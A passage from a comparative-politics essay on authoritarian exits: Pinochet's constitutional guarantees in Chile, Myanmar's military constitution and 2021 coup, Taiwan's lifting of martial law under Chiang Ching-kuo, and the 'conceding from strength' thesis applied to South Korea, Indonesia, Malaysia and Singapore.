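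CounterVortex's *Chile* gives the final result as 54.7 per cent for No and 43 per cent for Yes. ADST's *Chile's 1988 Plebiscite and the End of Pinochet's Dictatorship* (2014) puts the No vote at almost 56 per cent, which matches its share excluding blank and spoiled papers.

Pinochet had planned to use violence as a pretext for annulling the vote, according to US records that Kornbluh (2013) published for the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. The Archive adds that officials in his government told American intelligence agents and election monitors about the plan and later refused to carry it out. An informant told the US Defense Intelligence Agency that, at a final meeting, Pinochet asked the commanders for extraordinary powers so that the armed forces could seize the capital. Matthei refused, telling Pinochet that he had been the official candidate and had lost. Pinochet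 then asked Rodolfo Stange, head of the national police, and Humberto Gordon, who represented the army in the junta, and both also refused.

This account comes from one informant, and the agency noted that several versions were circulating. Matthei later gave a similar account. If it is broadly right, a constitution that Pinochet had approved left him dependent on men he could not simply overrule. They also had less to lose than he did, since the constitution protected their institutions whoever became president.

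### What Pinochet's regime kept

The 1980 constitution already gave the outgoing regime generous guarantees. The president could not dismiss the commanders of the armed forces without the consent of a National Security Council on which officers held four of the six seats. The Senate would have nine appointed members and 26 elected ones. Former presidents who had served a full term, as Pinochet would, could sit in the Senate for life. Constitutional amendments needed a three-fifths vote in both chambers, or two-thirds for the clauses on the military and other sensitive matters, and then the approval of a second Congress.

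After losing the plebiscite, the government amended the constitution before leaving office, and voters approved the changes in July 1989. Most accounts treat the amendments as a compromise with the opposition, but Albertus and Menaldo see them as mainly self-serving. The outgoing regime protected military budgets and promotions and cut the first elected president's term to four years because it expected to lose the election. Albertus and Menaldo's case is strong on those points but weaker on the Senate, where the amendments raised the number of elected members to 38 and so reduced the appointed share from about a quarter to a fifth. The opposition also got rid of the requirement that a second Congress approve constitutional amendments.

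The most ingenious protection was the electoral system. Each district elected two members of Congress, and a coalition could win both seats only by getting more than twice the votes of its nearest rival. A coalition with just over a third of the vote could therefore take half the seats. The designers knew from the 1988 results that the right could count on roughly that share. In 1989 the main right-wing alliance won 40 per cent of the lower-house seats with 34 per cent of the vote. In 2001 it won more than 47 per cent of the seats with 39 per cent of the vote.

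| Guarantee | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| Pinochet remains army commander | Until March 1998, as planned |
| Senate seat for life for Pinochet | He took it in 1998 and lost his immunity in 2000; a 2005 reform abolished such seats |
| Appointed senators | Until the 2005 reform |
| President cannot freely dismiss commanders | Until the 2005 reform |
| Two-seat districts that favour the second-largest coalition | Until a 2015 law, in time for the 2017 election |
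| Fixed share of state copper revenue for the armed forces | Until Congress voted to replace it in 2019 |
| Supermajorities for constitutional change | Congress lowered them to four-sevenths in 2022 |
| Amnesty for crimes of 1973–78 | Judges increasingly set it aside from the late 1990s |

The army also defended its position by less legal means. It put troops on alert in 1990 and sent soldiers in combat dress onto the streets of Santiago in 1993, when investigators were looking into cheques it had paid to Pinochet's son. The first elected president, Patricio Aylwin, avoided confronting the right directly, and his successor tried and failed to reduce the army's political role.

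Albertus and Menaldo ask why the major reform came only in 2005. It was partly because Pinochet had lost his influence. British police arrested him in London in 1998 at the request of a Spanish judge, and after he returned to Chile the courts pursued him until he died in 2006. The right's interests had also changed. By then three centre-left presidents in a row had appointed senators, so the appointed seats, which were meant to protect Pinochet's allies, had begun to help their opponents. The right gave up these seats in exchange for a stronger Congress and Constitutional Tribunal, and it kept the electoral system for another decade. Chileans rejected drafts of an entirely new constitution in 2022 and 2023.

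### Whether such constitutions protect the rulers who write them

Geddes doubted in 1999 that exit guarantees mattered much in the long run. Most new democracies had prosecuted few or no members of the old regime, whether or not they had promised an amnesty. South Korea's army left power from a position of strength, but Korean courts later punished the former military rulers more severely than most countries had punished rulers who left from a weaker position.

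*Dealing with Dictators* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2014) examined what happened to the last dictator in 113 transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004. Where the new democracy used a constitution written under dictatorship, 5 of 54 rulers (about 9 per cent) were exiled, imprisoned or killed within a year of leaving office, compared with 14 of 59 (about 24 per cent) in the other cases. The difference remained when the study allowed for income, civil war, the ruler's age and other factors.

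They suggest several reasons why a democracy might respect rules that its enemies wrote. Opponents of the constitution have to agree on a replacement, which is difficult. If the text is clear, officers and their allies can also see when someone has violated it and react together. And a government that ignores one inconvenient clause gives others an excuse to ignore the rest.

The results do not settle whether the constitution itself protects former rulers, because a ruler strong enough to impose one may also be strong enough to avoid prison without it. Albertus and Menaldo tried to separate the constitution's effect from the ruler's strength by using the state's capacity and the strength of its legislature under dictatorship to predict which constitutions survived. But both could also affect a former ruler's safety in other ways, and the method assumes they did not. The one-year limit also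 leaves out later punishment, so Pinochet counts as unpunished even though he later spent 16 months under arrest in Britain.

Albertus and Menaldo's case study of Chile has a similar gap. They list the leading officials of Pinochet's last years and find that hardly any went to prison, but the list leaves out Manuel Contreras, who ran the secret police in the 1970s. He went to prison in 1995 for organizing a murder in Washington that the amnesty had specifically excluded, and he died in custody with sentences totalling more than 500 years. Chile's guarantees protected the generals who negotiated the exit much better than the men who had carried out the early repression.

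### Myanmar opens and closes

Aung San Suu Kyi's National League for Democracy (NLD) won about four-fifths of the seats in Myanmar's 1990 election, but the generals refused to let parliament meet. In August 2003 the prime minister, General Khin Nyunt, announced a seven-step roadmap to what he called a disciplined democracy. A convention of largely hand-picked delegates would finish drafting the principles of a constitution, and a referendum and elections would follow. His colleagues removed him the next year but kept the plan. They held the referendum in May 2008, days after a cyclone had killed more than 100,000 people, and reported 92 per cent in favour.

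The constitution gave the armed forces a quarter of the seats in both houses of parliament. Amendments to its main provisions needed the votes of more than three-quarters of all members, so the army could block any of them. The commander-in-chief named the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs. Anyone with a foreign spouse or child could not become president, which ruled out Suu Kyi. *Elite-Initiated Democratization*, by Fearon and Francois, describes the arrangement as a division of the state. An elected party could pass laws and run the other ministries but could not enforce a policy in the army's areas. But it could resign, which would deprive the system of its legitimacy.

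The NLD boycotted the first election, in November 2010, and the army's Union Solidarity and Development Party (USDP) won easily. The new president, Thein Sein, had been the junta's prime minister, and few people expected much of him. Within two years he had met Suu Kyi, released hundreds of political prisoners, legalized trade unions and ended pre-publication censorship of newspapers. He also suspended a large Chinese-backed dam that had provoked protests. The NLD entered parliament in 2012 after winning 43 of 45 seats in by-elections.

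IISS's *War by other means* (2026) argues that the army intended Myanmar's reforms to help it manage its political and armed opponents while it continued to rule through the USDP, and that they were never a genuine turn towards liberal democracy. This fits the constitution, but perhaps fits Thein Sein less well. After his party lost heavily in 2015, he congratulated Suu Kyi and handed over power on time.

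The NLD won almost four-fifths of the elected seats in that election. Despite protests from the military members of parliament, it then created the post of state counsellor, which let Suu Kyi lead the government without becoming president. In March 2020 it proposed to reduce the army's share of seats in stages, but the army vetoed the proposal. In November the NLD won again by a larger margin, and the USDP took only 33 seats. The army alleged vast fraud, but the election commission found no evidence of fraud that would have changed the outcome. On 1 February 2021, hours before the new parliament was due to meet, soldiers arrested Suu Kyi and President Win Myint. A vice-president nominated by the military members took over and used a constitutional emergency clause to transfer power to the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing.

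Protests, killings by the security forces and then civil war followed. Before holding elections again, the army annulled the 2020 result and dissolved the NLD, according to BNI's *Military-aligned USDP declared winner of 2025-2026 elections by Myanmar’s military junta* (2026). FIDH's *From Sham to Scam* (2026) reports that new rules excluded the parties that had won more than 90 per cent of the seats in 2020. Voting took place on three dates in December and January, but fighting prevented it in 67 of the country's 330 townships. Newsday (2026) reported that the USDP won 339 seats, which together with the army's reserved 166 made up about 86 per cent of parliament. Officials put turnout at about 54 per cent.

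Parliament made Min Aung Hlaing president on 3 April 2026 with 429 votes, as BNI's *Myanmar coup leader Min Aung Hlaing appointed president in military-led election* (2026) reports. He gave up command of the army because the constitution does not let one person hold both posts. The Associated Press's *Myanmar’s president outlines policy road map, criticises ASEAN peace plan* (2026) reports that in a July speech he promised elections in 2027 for places that had not voted and said military conscription would continue. In September he joined the USDP, according to DVB's *Min Aung Hlaing joins Union Solidarity and Development Party* (2026).

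### Why Chile's guarantees held and Myanmar's did not

On paper, Myanmar's army kept more power than Chile's did. Chile's commanders had allies in the Senate and a say in their own dismissal, but an elected president ran every ministry. Myanmar's commander controlled the police and could block constitutional change with the votes of officers he had appointed. Those officers used their veto successfully in 2020, less than a year before the coup, so it is hard to explain the coup as a response to a broken guarantee.

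Election results offer a better explanation. Pinochet received 43 per cent in a vote that he lost, and parties friendly to his regime went on winning more than a third of the vote, which the electoral system turned into nearly half the seats. Chile's officers therefore had elected politicians to defend their privileges, and those politicians had their own reasons to keep the system going. Myanmar's generals kept an electoral system in which the leading candidate in each constituency takes the seat. In 2015 the army's party, the USDP, won about 28 per cent of the lower-house vote but less than a tenth of the elected seats. Because a quarter of all seats were reserved for the army, the USDP needed only about a third of the elected seats for the two to control parliament, but it fell far short in both elections. If the generals expected to keep governing through the USDP, as IISS argues, the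 constitution had already failed to secure this, even though every clause protecting the army was still in place.

The rules that the generals changed after the coup suggest that protection from civilians was no longer enough for them. They left the reserved seats and the veto alone, but banned the party that had beaten them and filled some of the elected seats by proportional representation. This evidence is not conclusive, since any army that feared losing would want to ban its strongest rival.

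Min Aung Hlaing also had personal reasons to act. He was due to retire in July 2021, when he turned 65, and would have lost the command that protected him. Pinochet, by contrast, left the presidency knowing that he would command the army for another eight years. The immunity clause in Myanmar's constitution covered the old junta, but Min Aung Hlaing had led the army during its 2017 campaign against the Rohingya minority, which drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh and led to a genocide case at the International Court of Justice. It is impossible to know how much these concerns influenced him, but the system protected the army and offered him little personally unless he could become president, and the election had ended that hope.

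On the night of the plebiscite, Pinochet was no more satisfied with his guarantees, and he too wanted to overturn the result. But the heads of the air force and police commanded their own forces, sat in the junta and could refuse him under the constitution. Even the army's representative would not agree. In Myanmar, the navy and air force answered to the same commander as the army, and no senior officer is known to have tried to stop the coup. Decades of war with ethnic armies, which Chile had not experienced, may also have made Myanmar's officers more willing to believe that the country would break up without them. Geddes lists territorial integrity among the things officers value most.

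## Taiwan: Chiang Ching-kuo lifts martial law

The Kuomintang (KMT) ruled Taiwan from 1945 to 2000. Unlike a military regime, it could not return to the barracks if it gave up power. It nevertheless let its opponents form a party in 1986 and ended martial law in 1987, after 38 years. Chiang Ching-kuo, the president and party chairman, made both decisions. He had earlier spent about fifteen years running the security services that enforced these restrictions.

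### The party and its policeman

The KMT governed China until the Communists defeated it in 1949. Its leader, Chiang Kai-shek, then fled to Taiwan with well over a million soldiers, officials and relatives. The island had been a Japanese colony until 1945, and in 1947 KMT troops had killed thousands of people while putting down an uprising there. About 85 per cent of the population counted as Taiwanese, but mainlanders held most of the senior posts.

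Soviet advisers helped the KMT organize itself on Leninist lines in the 1920s, with a central committee, political officers in the army and no tolerance of rivals. Its doctrine was less Leninist, as Chou and Nathan (1987) explain in *Democratizing Transition in Taiwan*. The party promised to lead the country gradually to constitutional democracy, so it kept the 1947 constitution and presented its restrictions as wartime measures. Martial law banned new parties and let military courts try civilians. Emergency clauses called the Temporary Provisions gave the president almost unlimited power. Legislators elected on the mainland in the 1940s were to keep their seats until the KMT could return there and hold new elections. In 1986 they still made up 222 of the legislature's 323 members. Taiwan's voters elected local officials and, from 1969, a small number of additional legislators.

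Chiang Ching-kuo was Chiang Kai-shek's son. At 15 he went to Moscow to study, and Stalin kept him in the Soviet Union until 1937, as Engelsberg Ideas' *Chiang Ching-kuo* recounts. In 1950 his father put him in charge of intelligence and security. During the White Terror that followed, his agents arrested, tortured and killed suspected communists, supporters of Taiwanese independence and other critics of the regime. He set up a prison for political detainees on Green Island, off the south-east coast. In 1953 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, rebuked him for violating basic human rights.

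Chiang became premier in 1972 and president in 1978. In December 1979 an opposition rally in Kaohsiung ended in fighting with the police. The government arrested more than 60 people, and a military court gave eight of them severe sentences. Taiwan's Transitional Justice Commission, a government body that investigated past abuses, found that Chiang had supervised the crackdown. According to the Taipei Times (2022), the commission quoted a diary entry in which he planned to "make a clean sweep" of his enemies and tear them out by the root. In February 1980 one defendant's mother and two daughters were murdered in a house that the police were watching, and the case remains unsolved.

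### Closing off the other successors

By 1984 Chiang was in his seventies and seriously ill with diabetes. He had been promoting Taiwanese politicians since he became premier, though mainlanders kept control of the army and police. That year he chose Lee Teng-hui, a Taiwanese agricultural economist, as vice-president, which made Lee his constitutional successor. Every obvious rival was senior to Lee. The historian Lee Fu-chung (2020), in *從威權統治到民主化*, doubts that anyone will know why Chiang picked him. Chiang had also removed General Wang Sheng, a leading hardliner, as head of the army's political department.

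In October 1984 gunmen killed Henry Liu, the Chinese-American author of an unflattering biography of Chiang, at his home in California. A court in Taiwan convicted the head of military intelligence of instigating the murder, and Chiang's second son, Hsiao-wu, was rumoured to be involved. In 1985 Chiang told *Time* that none of his family would be a candidate for president. He repeated this in December and added that the military would not take over either. He then posted Hsiao-wu to the Taiwanese trade mission in Singapore. These steps made Lee's succession more likely, but they did not commit the KMT to sharing power.

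### The autumn of 1986

In March 1986 Chiang told the KMT's central committee that it was time to move closer to constitutional democracy, and in April he appointed twelve senior members to study reform. In May he let party officials meet the opposition, then known as the *tangwai* ("outside the party"), through four mediators. The *tangwai* already had a policy association that worked much like a party. Chou and Nathan cite observers who believed Chiang hoped to legalize the association in order to delay the formation of a real party until after the December elections. Many *tangwai* politicians refused to register under a law that did not apply to the KMT. The talks broke down as courts jailed opposition figures for libel, and in September crowds defied martial law to protest in Taipei.

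On 28 September the *tangwai* met at Taipei's Grand Hotel, in a room supposedly booked for the Rotary Club, to settle their list of candidates. Moderates suggested a committee to prepare for a new party. Others wanted to found it immediately, since the government was less likely to arrest people while they were official candidates. In the end 132 of those present signed a declaration founding the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), and some left the hotel expecting arrest.

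The security services reportedly had a list of 140 people to detain (You 1993, *Elite Politics in the Process of Taiwan’s Regime Change (1984-1987)*). When the police gave Chiang a list half an hour after the announcement, he replied that arresting people would not solve the problem (Chang 2013, *Chiang Chang-kuo and the Democratization of Taiwan*). Chiang met party, army and intelligence chiefs the next day. The KMT then accepted a formula proposed by the political scientist Hu Fu, one of the mediators, that the DPP was still being formed and so the government could wait. The DPP remained illegal, but its founders were not arrested.

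On 7 October Chiang gave an interview to Katharine Graham, who chaired the company that owned the *Washington Post* and *Newsweek*. He told her that his government would soon propose lifting martial law and was studying how to legalize new parties. These parties would have to respect the constitution, oppose communism and have nothing to do with the independence movement. The KMT's Central Standing Committee did not approve the two reforms until 15 October. By then Chiang's promise was public in Washington, which probably made it more difficult for hardliners to resist the reforms.

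They soon had an excuse to try. On 30 November about 10,000 people gathered at Taiwan's main airport to welcome Hsu Hsin-liang, an exiled politician who had called for armed revolution, and many fought with police. The government kept Hsu out but held the elections six days later, and the illegal DPP campaigned openly. It won 12 seats in the legislature with about 22 per cent of the vote. The KMT won 69 per cent of the vote and more than 80 per cent of the seats at stake.

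### What changed by January 1988

Martial law ended at midnight on 14 July 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Martial Law in Taiwan to End Tonight* reported that new parties still had to oppose communism and support unification with China. A National Security Law moved civilian cases to civilian courts but barred people already convicted by military courts from appealing. In You's view, this clause protected the army and security services from embarrassment or revenge. If so, it worked as an exit guarantee, although the KMT was not leaving office. The government then allowed people to visit relatives in China and, on 1 January 1988, lifted its ban on new newspapers. Chiang died on 13 January.

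Taiwan had liberalized but not democratized. In *轉型正義、民主防衛與台灣* (2021), the historian Chen Tsui-lien likewise distinguishes the restoration of rights under Chiang in 1987 from the democratic reforms that began under Lee in 1991.

| | When Chiang died | By the 1996 election |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition parties | Tolerated, but not yet legal | Legal since 1989 |
| Legislature | Taiwan's voters chose fewer than a quarter of members | Taiwan's voters had chosen every member since 1992 |
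| President | Chosen by a National Assembly mostly elected in 1947 | Chosen directly by voters |
| Temporary Provisions | In force | Abolished in 1991 |
| Peaceful advocacy of independence | A crime | Legal since 1992 |

### Lee Teng-hui and the students

Lee became president within hours of Chiang's death, but the constitution did not make him chairman of the KMT. Conservatives close to Chiang Kai-shek's widow tried to keep him from getting the post. James Soong, a deputy secretary-general who had been Chiang's personal secretary, says in *The Inside Story of Taiwan's Quiet Revolution* (Soong, 2022) that his intervention secured it for Lee. Lee became acting chairman on 27 January, and a party congress confirmed him that July. Lee Fu-chung thinks that without the chairmanship, Lee Teng-hui could not have made the party machine carry out his reforms.

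In February 1990 Lee's opponents in the KMT tried to deny him the party's nomination for a full term. The following month thousands of students occupied the square in front of Chiang Kai-shek's memorial hall in Taipei. They wanted the government to dissolve the old National Assembly, abolish the Temporary Provisions, hold a national conference on reform and set a timetable. Lee met their representatives and promised the conference. It met that summer, with DPP members taking part, and agreed to end the emergency system and revise the constitution. The Council of Grand Justices, Taiwan's constitutional court, ordered the remaining members of parliament elected on the mainland to retire by the end of 1991.

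Lee was already planning some kind of conference before the students protested, but they gave him evidence of public support against the conservatives and made demands specific enough to hold him to. Students protested again in May 1991, after investigators entered a university campus and arrested a graduate student for promoting independence. Parliament soon repealed the harshest sedition law, and in 1992 it narrowed the criminal code so that peaceful advocacy was no longer an offence.

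Voters elected a new National Assembly in December 1991 and a new legislature a year later. The 1992 vote can reasonably be called Taiwan's founding election, though voters still could not choose the president. A constitutional amendment in 1994 provided for a direct presidential election. Lee won it in March 1996 with 54 per cent of the vote, while China held missile tests and military exercises nearby.

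### Which pressures mattered

Taiwan's diplomatic losses came too early to explain the reforms on their own. It lost its seat at the United Nations in 1971, Japanese recognition in 1972 and American recognition at the start of 1979. By the end of that year only 21 countries still recognized it. These losses made it harder for the government to claim that an unelected parliament represented all of China. Yet it arrested the Kaohsiung organizers the same year the United States withdrew recognition.

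Isolation made Taiwan more dependent on American goodwill. The United States bought 48 per cent of its exports in 1985 and was its main arms supplier. The Liu murder therefore did unusual damage, and it discredited the agencies most opposed to reform. It was also among the reasons the KMT agreed to talk to the opposition, according to You. But the regime did not become more tolerant at once. Mooney (1987), in *A Break With the Past*, reports that a monitoring group counted 187 acts of censorship in 1984, compared with about 30 a year before. From March 1985 agents seized more than 20,000 magazines.

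The US Congress put less pressure on Taiwan than the critics of Taiwan among its members wanted. In August 1986 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a resolution calling for opposition parties, free speech and a fully elected parliament. House leaders withdrew it before the full chamber could vote, as the International Committee for Human Rights in Taiwan complained in *The opposition establishes a political party* (1986). The resolution carried no penalties, so it could put pressure on Chiang only through his concern for Taiwan's image.

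At home, the opposition's share of the vote had stayed close to 30 per cent since 1980, but it had become much better organized and much more willing to break the law. Chang cites about 3,000 street protests between 1983 and 1986. Repression had also begun to help the opposition, as relatives and lawyers of the Kaohsiung defendants won election after election. But these elections also showed that the KMT could count on about 70 per cent of the vote, which fits the idea of conceding to thrive.

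The older problem behind the election results was that a mainlander elite governed a Taiwanese majority. Chiang surprised many people around this time by declaring that he too was Taiwanese. You infers that he feared the mainlanders, who had nowhere else to go, would use up the goodwill of the Taiwanese. Mainlander rule dated from the 1940s, so it explains the direction of reform better than its timing. Chiang's failing health and the approaching succession were new. Chou and Nathan suggest that he preferred to carry out difficult reforms himself because his successors would have less authority.

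### Who deserves the credit

KMT insiders say Chiang planned the reform. Ma Ying-jeou, then a deputy secretary-general of the party and later president, gave this account in Washington in February 1987, in a talk that Lasater (1987) published in *Democracy in China, Part 2*. Ma said the October decisions came out of the task force appointed in April, and that the party wanted to carry out Sun Yat-sen's democratic principles, preserve stability and improve Taiwan's image. Soong likewise presents Chiang as having decided to democratize Taiwan. Both men knew Chiang's working habits well, but they also owed him their careers, and Ma was speaking as a party official.

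You rejects the description of Chiang as the architect of Taiwan's democracy and says he could more accurately be called the architect of its authoritarian system. In You's view, the KMT tried to preserve martial law until the founding of the DPP made it useless. Chang argues that Chiang chose reform because by 1986 it had become less damaging than repression. The sociologist Chiu Hei-yuan points out in Academia Sinica's *A dictator or democratic reformer?* that Chiang's rule was free of martial law for less than six months of his sixteen years as premier and president.

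The order of events doesn't fully support either side. T'ao Bai-ch'uan, a mediator in the 1986 talks and an adviser to Chiang, said that the March party meeting had passed no resolution on martial law. The task force's June proposals were vague, and it endorsed the main reforms only after Chiang had announced them to Graham. This weakens Ma's account. But in July, two months before the DPP was founded, even *Changing Taiwan's anachronistic political system* (International Committee for Human Rights in Taiwan, 1986), a foreign-based newsletter sharply critical of the KMT, noted press reports that the government was considering a timetable for ending martial law. The DPP's founders probably forced Chiang to accept a real party earlier than he wanted, but he seems to have already been considering an end to martial law.

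Chiang also had more than one way to respond to the pressure. The security chiefs faced the same protests and wanted arrests, as Chiang himself had in 1979. You concedes that no successor would have been powerful enough to end martial law. Lee Teng-hui went further in a memoir he wrote long after breaking with the KMT. According to a history column in the Taipei Times, he said that only Chiang would have dared to end martial law, and that the old parliament would never have listened to Lee without Chiang's earlier decisions.

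Lee Teng-hui's part was at least as large as Chiang's. Lee Fu-chung argues that Lee Teng-hui could easily have kept the party-state going in 1988, since the KMT controlled every level of government and the DPP had only a few seats in parliament. Chiang had not publicly committed to a fully elected parliament or direct presidential elections. His task force had proposed adding many more elected seats, but it was still working on the details a year before he died.

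## Ruling parties that gave up dictatorship expecting to win elections

The Kuomintang kept Taiwan's presidency for almost thirteen years after it lifted martial law. The political scientists Dan Slater and Joseph Wong think the party had expected to stay in power. In a passage quoted in Democracy Paradox's *The Democratization of Taiwan* (2022), they write that it conceded democracy because free elections posed no real threat to its dominance. They argue that the ruling parties of South Korea and Indonesia also conceded democracy expecting to thrive.

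### How a strong party comes to concede

*Conceding and Thriving* (Slater and Wong 2012) starts from Geddes's point that party politicians simply want to hold office. Geddes concluded that ruling parties would negotiate an exit from power only when they were about to fall anyway. Slater and Wong think this overlooks that a party, unlike an army, can allow democracy and stay in office by winning free elections. If voters will keep the party in power, it doesn't need a dictatorship.

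Free elections are still a risk, and a party will take that risk only when it is strong. Slater and Wong trace that strength in Asia to capable states that produced decades of rapid growth. A party with such a record can campaign on it. Growth also creates a politically moderate middle class, which tends to prefer experienced rulers to untested reformers. Once the party allows free elections, its opponents lose their best argument against it, that it is undemocratic.

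A strong party has no reason to change until it receives a clear signal that its power has peaked. An election setback is the clearest signal, even if the election was unfair, although the party can blame the result on an unpopular leader. An economic crisis is a less clear signal because it is easier to blame on foreigners. Protest is most worrying when several social classes join in and deny the party's right to rule. The signal can also come from abroad, when a patron such as the United States threatens to withdraw its support.

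The party's leader must then choose to concede. Strong parties concentrate such decisions at the top, so Slater and Wong do not claim that most party members have to agree.

They call the best moment for reform the "bittersweet spot". At that point, the party has received bad news but is still well ahead of its rivals, and probably expects a large majority in a free election. If it waits until its popularity has collapsed, a free election will mean defeat and perhaps prosecution, so it may prefer to use force. Reform should therefore become more likely as a dominant party starts to weaken, but less likely if the decline goes too far. In E-International Relations' *Interview* (2024), Slater says that dictatorships may move further from democracy as they get weaker.

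In *From Development to Democracy* (2022), Slater and Wong restate the argument in terms of what rulers believe. According to Hanelt's (2023) review of the book, rulers need confidence both that they will win under democracy and that the country will remain stable. A party sure of its votes might still refuse to democratize if it expected disorder. Rulers tried some democratic reform in six of the book's twelve Asian cases. Croissant (2023), also reviewing the book, notes that reform produced strong democracies in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but remained incomplete or broke down in Indonesia, Thailand and Myanmar.

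### South Korea in 1987

General Chun Doo-hwan, who had seized power in 1979–80, ruled South Korea through the Democratic Justice Party (DJP). He had promised to step down in early 1988, which would be the country's first peaceful transfer of presidential power. Under his constitution, an electoral college would choose the next president. On 13 April 1987 he broke off talks with the opposition about changing this. On 10 June the DJP nominated Chun's choice, Roh Tae-woo, another former general. Protests began the same day, and the Los Angeles Times' *Kim's Party Backs New Protest Plan* reported thousands of injuries within two weeks.

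Students rioted most springs, but they usually lost public sympathy after a few days. In 1987 the protests lasted longer, spread to many cities and drew wider support, as the American diplomat Thomas Dunlop recalls in ADST's *Avoiding Martial Law in South Korea 1987* (2013). The police chief in Pusan, the second-largest city, said his men were exhausted and asked for soldiers. According to Dunlop, Chun decided on the night of 18 June to impose martial law and told his prime minister to announce it at midnight the next day. On the afternoon of 19 June, Ambassador James Lilley delivered a letter in which President Reagan warned that the alliance would come under severe strain if Chun cancelled the election. A few hours later the radio announced that the prime minister would not be speaking.

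Dunlop credits the letter only in part, because some of Chun's top commanders were giving him the same advice. American pressure continued in public on 26 June, when Gaston Sigur, a senior State Department official just back from Seoul, said at the White House that military steps offered no solution, according to a transcript in the Reagan Library's *Korea (06/19/1987)*.

Three days later Roh accepted the opposition's main demand, a direct presidential election. He also promised press freedom and an amnesty that would include Kim Dae-jung, one of the two main opposition leaders. Denney (2013), in *The Strength to Concede in Developmental Asia*, summarizes why Slater and Wong count this as conceding from strength. The regime could see from the protests and American pressure that its best days were over, but it had a strong economic record, a middle class with interests close to its own, and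 a divided opposition.

The election on 16 December went well for the regime.

| Candidate | Share of the vote |
|---|---|
| Roh Tae-woo (DJP) | 36.6% |
| Kim Young-sam | 28.0% |
| Kim Dae-jung | 27.1% |
| Kim Jong-pil | 8.1% |

It seems the DJP could not count on a large majority. It had won about 35 per cent of the vote in the legislative elections of 1981 and 1985, and Roh won about the same share. The two leading opposition candidates together won 55 per cent. Roh needed them to run against each other, but in June they still led the same party. He could reasonably hope that they would split, because they had been rivals since 1970 and his amnesty allowed Kim Dae-jung to stand.

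There is also evidence that the regime feared losing. Declassified American intelligence obtained by the South China Morning Post describes detailed plans to fix the vote, including ballot tampering, and to crack down on any unrest that followed. Rulers sure of winning would have little need for such plans, but Roh's closest aide told the newspaper that the reports were groundless. It is unclear how much of the plan was carried out, and a reporter who had covered the election recalled much later, in Asia Times, that most people thought it honest. Even if the regime was afraid late in the campaign, that does not show what Roh believed in June. He most likely took a gamble with fair odds after martial law, Chun's first choice, had come to look more dangerous.

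The concession probably improved those odds. Denney reports Wong's argument that the protest movement was united by little except opposition to dictatorship, so it lost its common cause once Roh had promised democracy. The DJP won only 34 per cent of the vote in the legislative election of April 1988 and lost its majority. In 1990 it merged with the parties of Kim Young-sam and Kim Jong-pil, and Kim Young-sam won the presidency for the merged party in 1992 with 42 per cent. Kim Dae-jung finally defeated the ruling camp in December 1997. Roh fared worse under democracy than his party did, as both he and Chun went to prison while Kim Young-sam was president.

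### Indonesia in 1998 and 1999

Indonesia is the hardest of the three cases to describe as a concession from strength, and Slater and Wong admit it is the most controversial. General Suharto had ruled since the 1960s through the army and Golkar, a government party that won 74.5 per cent of the vote in the managed election of 1997. The Asian financial crisis then ruined his economic record. In May 1998 riots killed more than a thousand people, students occupied the parliament grounds, and his ministers deserted him. He resigned on 21 May.

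His vice-president, B. J. Habibie, had no following of his own and faced protesters who wanted him gone too. Within months he freed political prisoners, lifted controls on the press and allowed new parties. He also called an early election for June 1999, in which Golkar won 22 per cent of the vote, well behind the 34 per cent of Megawati Sukarnoputri's Democratic Party of Struggle. In October the assembly that chose the president rejected Habibie's report on his time in office by 355 votes to 322, and he withdrew from the contest.

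The leader who conceded lost office within seventeen months, and his party lost more than two-thirds of its vote. Slater and Wong answer that Golkar kept its national organization and used it to join every coalition government up to when they wrote in 2012. It also came first in the 2004 election, with less than 22 per cent of the vote. They conclude that a party may need less strength to concede successfully than the Taiwanese and Korean cases suggest.

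Gammon (2023), in *Dictating democratisation*, partly agrees. He thinks major change was almost inevitable once the unrest threatened to make the country ungovernable, but he calls the reforms that followed an "inside job" by members of the old regime. In his view, Indonesian democracy survived partly because they knew they could do well in it. The theory is therefore better at explaining why Golkar's politicians did not try to reverse the opening than why it began. Myanmar's generals, whose party could not win a free election, reversed their own country's opening.

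Another explanation for Habibie's choice comes from the political scientist Michael Miller. He argues that democratization is most likely when it will shift power least, either because rulers expect to be strong in a democracy or because they are already weak, according to Democracy Paradox's *Democratization Through Strength* (2022). Habibie was already weak, so refusing elections would have preserved little power.

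### Malaysia and Singapore

The same financial crisis reached Malaysia, where the United Malays National Organisation (UMNO) had led every government since independence. In 1998 Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad sacked and prosecuted his finance minister, Anwar Ibrahim, and repressed the reform movement that formed in response. Slater and Wong think UMNO had reached its bittersweet spot but missed the chance to democratize, partly because the signal was ambiguous and partly because Mahathir was unusually willing to use coercion.

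UMNO and its allies won the next election, in 1999, with about 56 per cent of the vote. In 2013 they won only 47 per cent, fewer votes than the opposition, but skewed constituencies gave them 60 per cent of the seats. Prime Minister Najib Razak's part in the theft of billions of dollars from a state investment fund damaged them further. In May 2018 UMNO's coalition won only 34 per cent of the vote and 79 of the 222 seats, and it lost power for the first time. Najib went to prison in 2022. In the election that November the coalition won just 30 seats, and UMNO became a junior partner in a government led by Anwar.

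Singapore's People's Action Party (PAP) has never come close to such a defeat. Votes are counted honestly, but the party has long benefited from a compliant press, defamation suits against opponents and electoral districts that are hard for small parties to contest. In *Democratising Singapore's Developmental State*, Slater argues that the PAP would surely remain dominant under full democracy. He expects its relations with the most productive parts of society to get worse if it refuses reform.

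The PAP's vote fell to 60 per cent in 2011, which Slater and Wong saw as an ideal moment to concede. It recovered to 70 per cent in 2015 and fell again to 61 per cent in 2020. According to Gammon, Slater and Wong's book suggested that another poor result in the election due by 2025 would force the party to choose between reforming while dominant and risking UMNO's fate. Instead, in May 2025, under a new prime minister, Lawrence Wong, the PAP won almost 66 per cent of the vote and 87 of the 97 elected seats. The Workers' Party, the only opposition party in parliament, kept its ten seats. The PAP now has less reason to concede than it had in 2011, and is no closer to doing so. In January 2026 the prime minister removed the Workers' Party's leader, Pritam Singh, as official leader of the opposition, after the High Court had upheld his conviction for lying to a parliamentary committee.

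Wealth cannot explain why these two parties refused, since Singapore has long been richer than Taiwan or South Korea. In the 2024 interview, Slater says he and Wong found that countries with similar kinds of development made the same choice. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all democratized from strength, while Singapore, Malaysia and Hong Kong, all formerly under British rule, avoided it. This pattern is awkward for a theory in which the outcome finally depends on a leader's choice, because leaders in the same group always chose alike. Something about the states they inherited may have mattered more than how they read the signals.

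### Did they jump or were they pushed?

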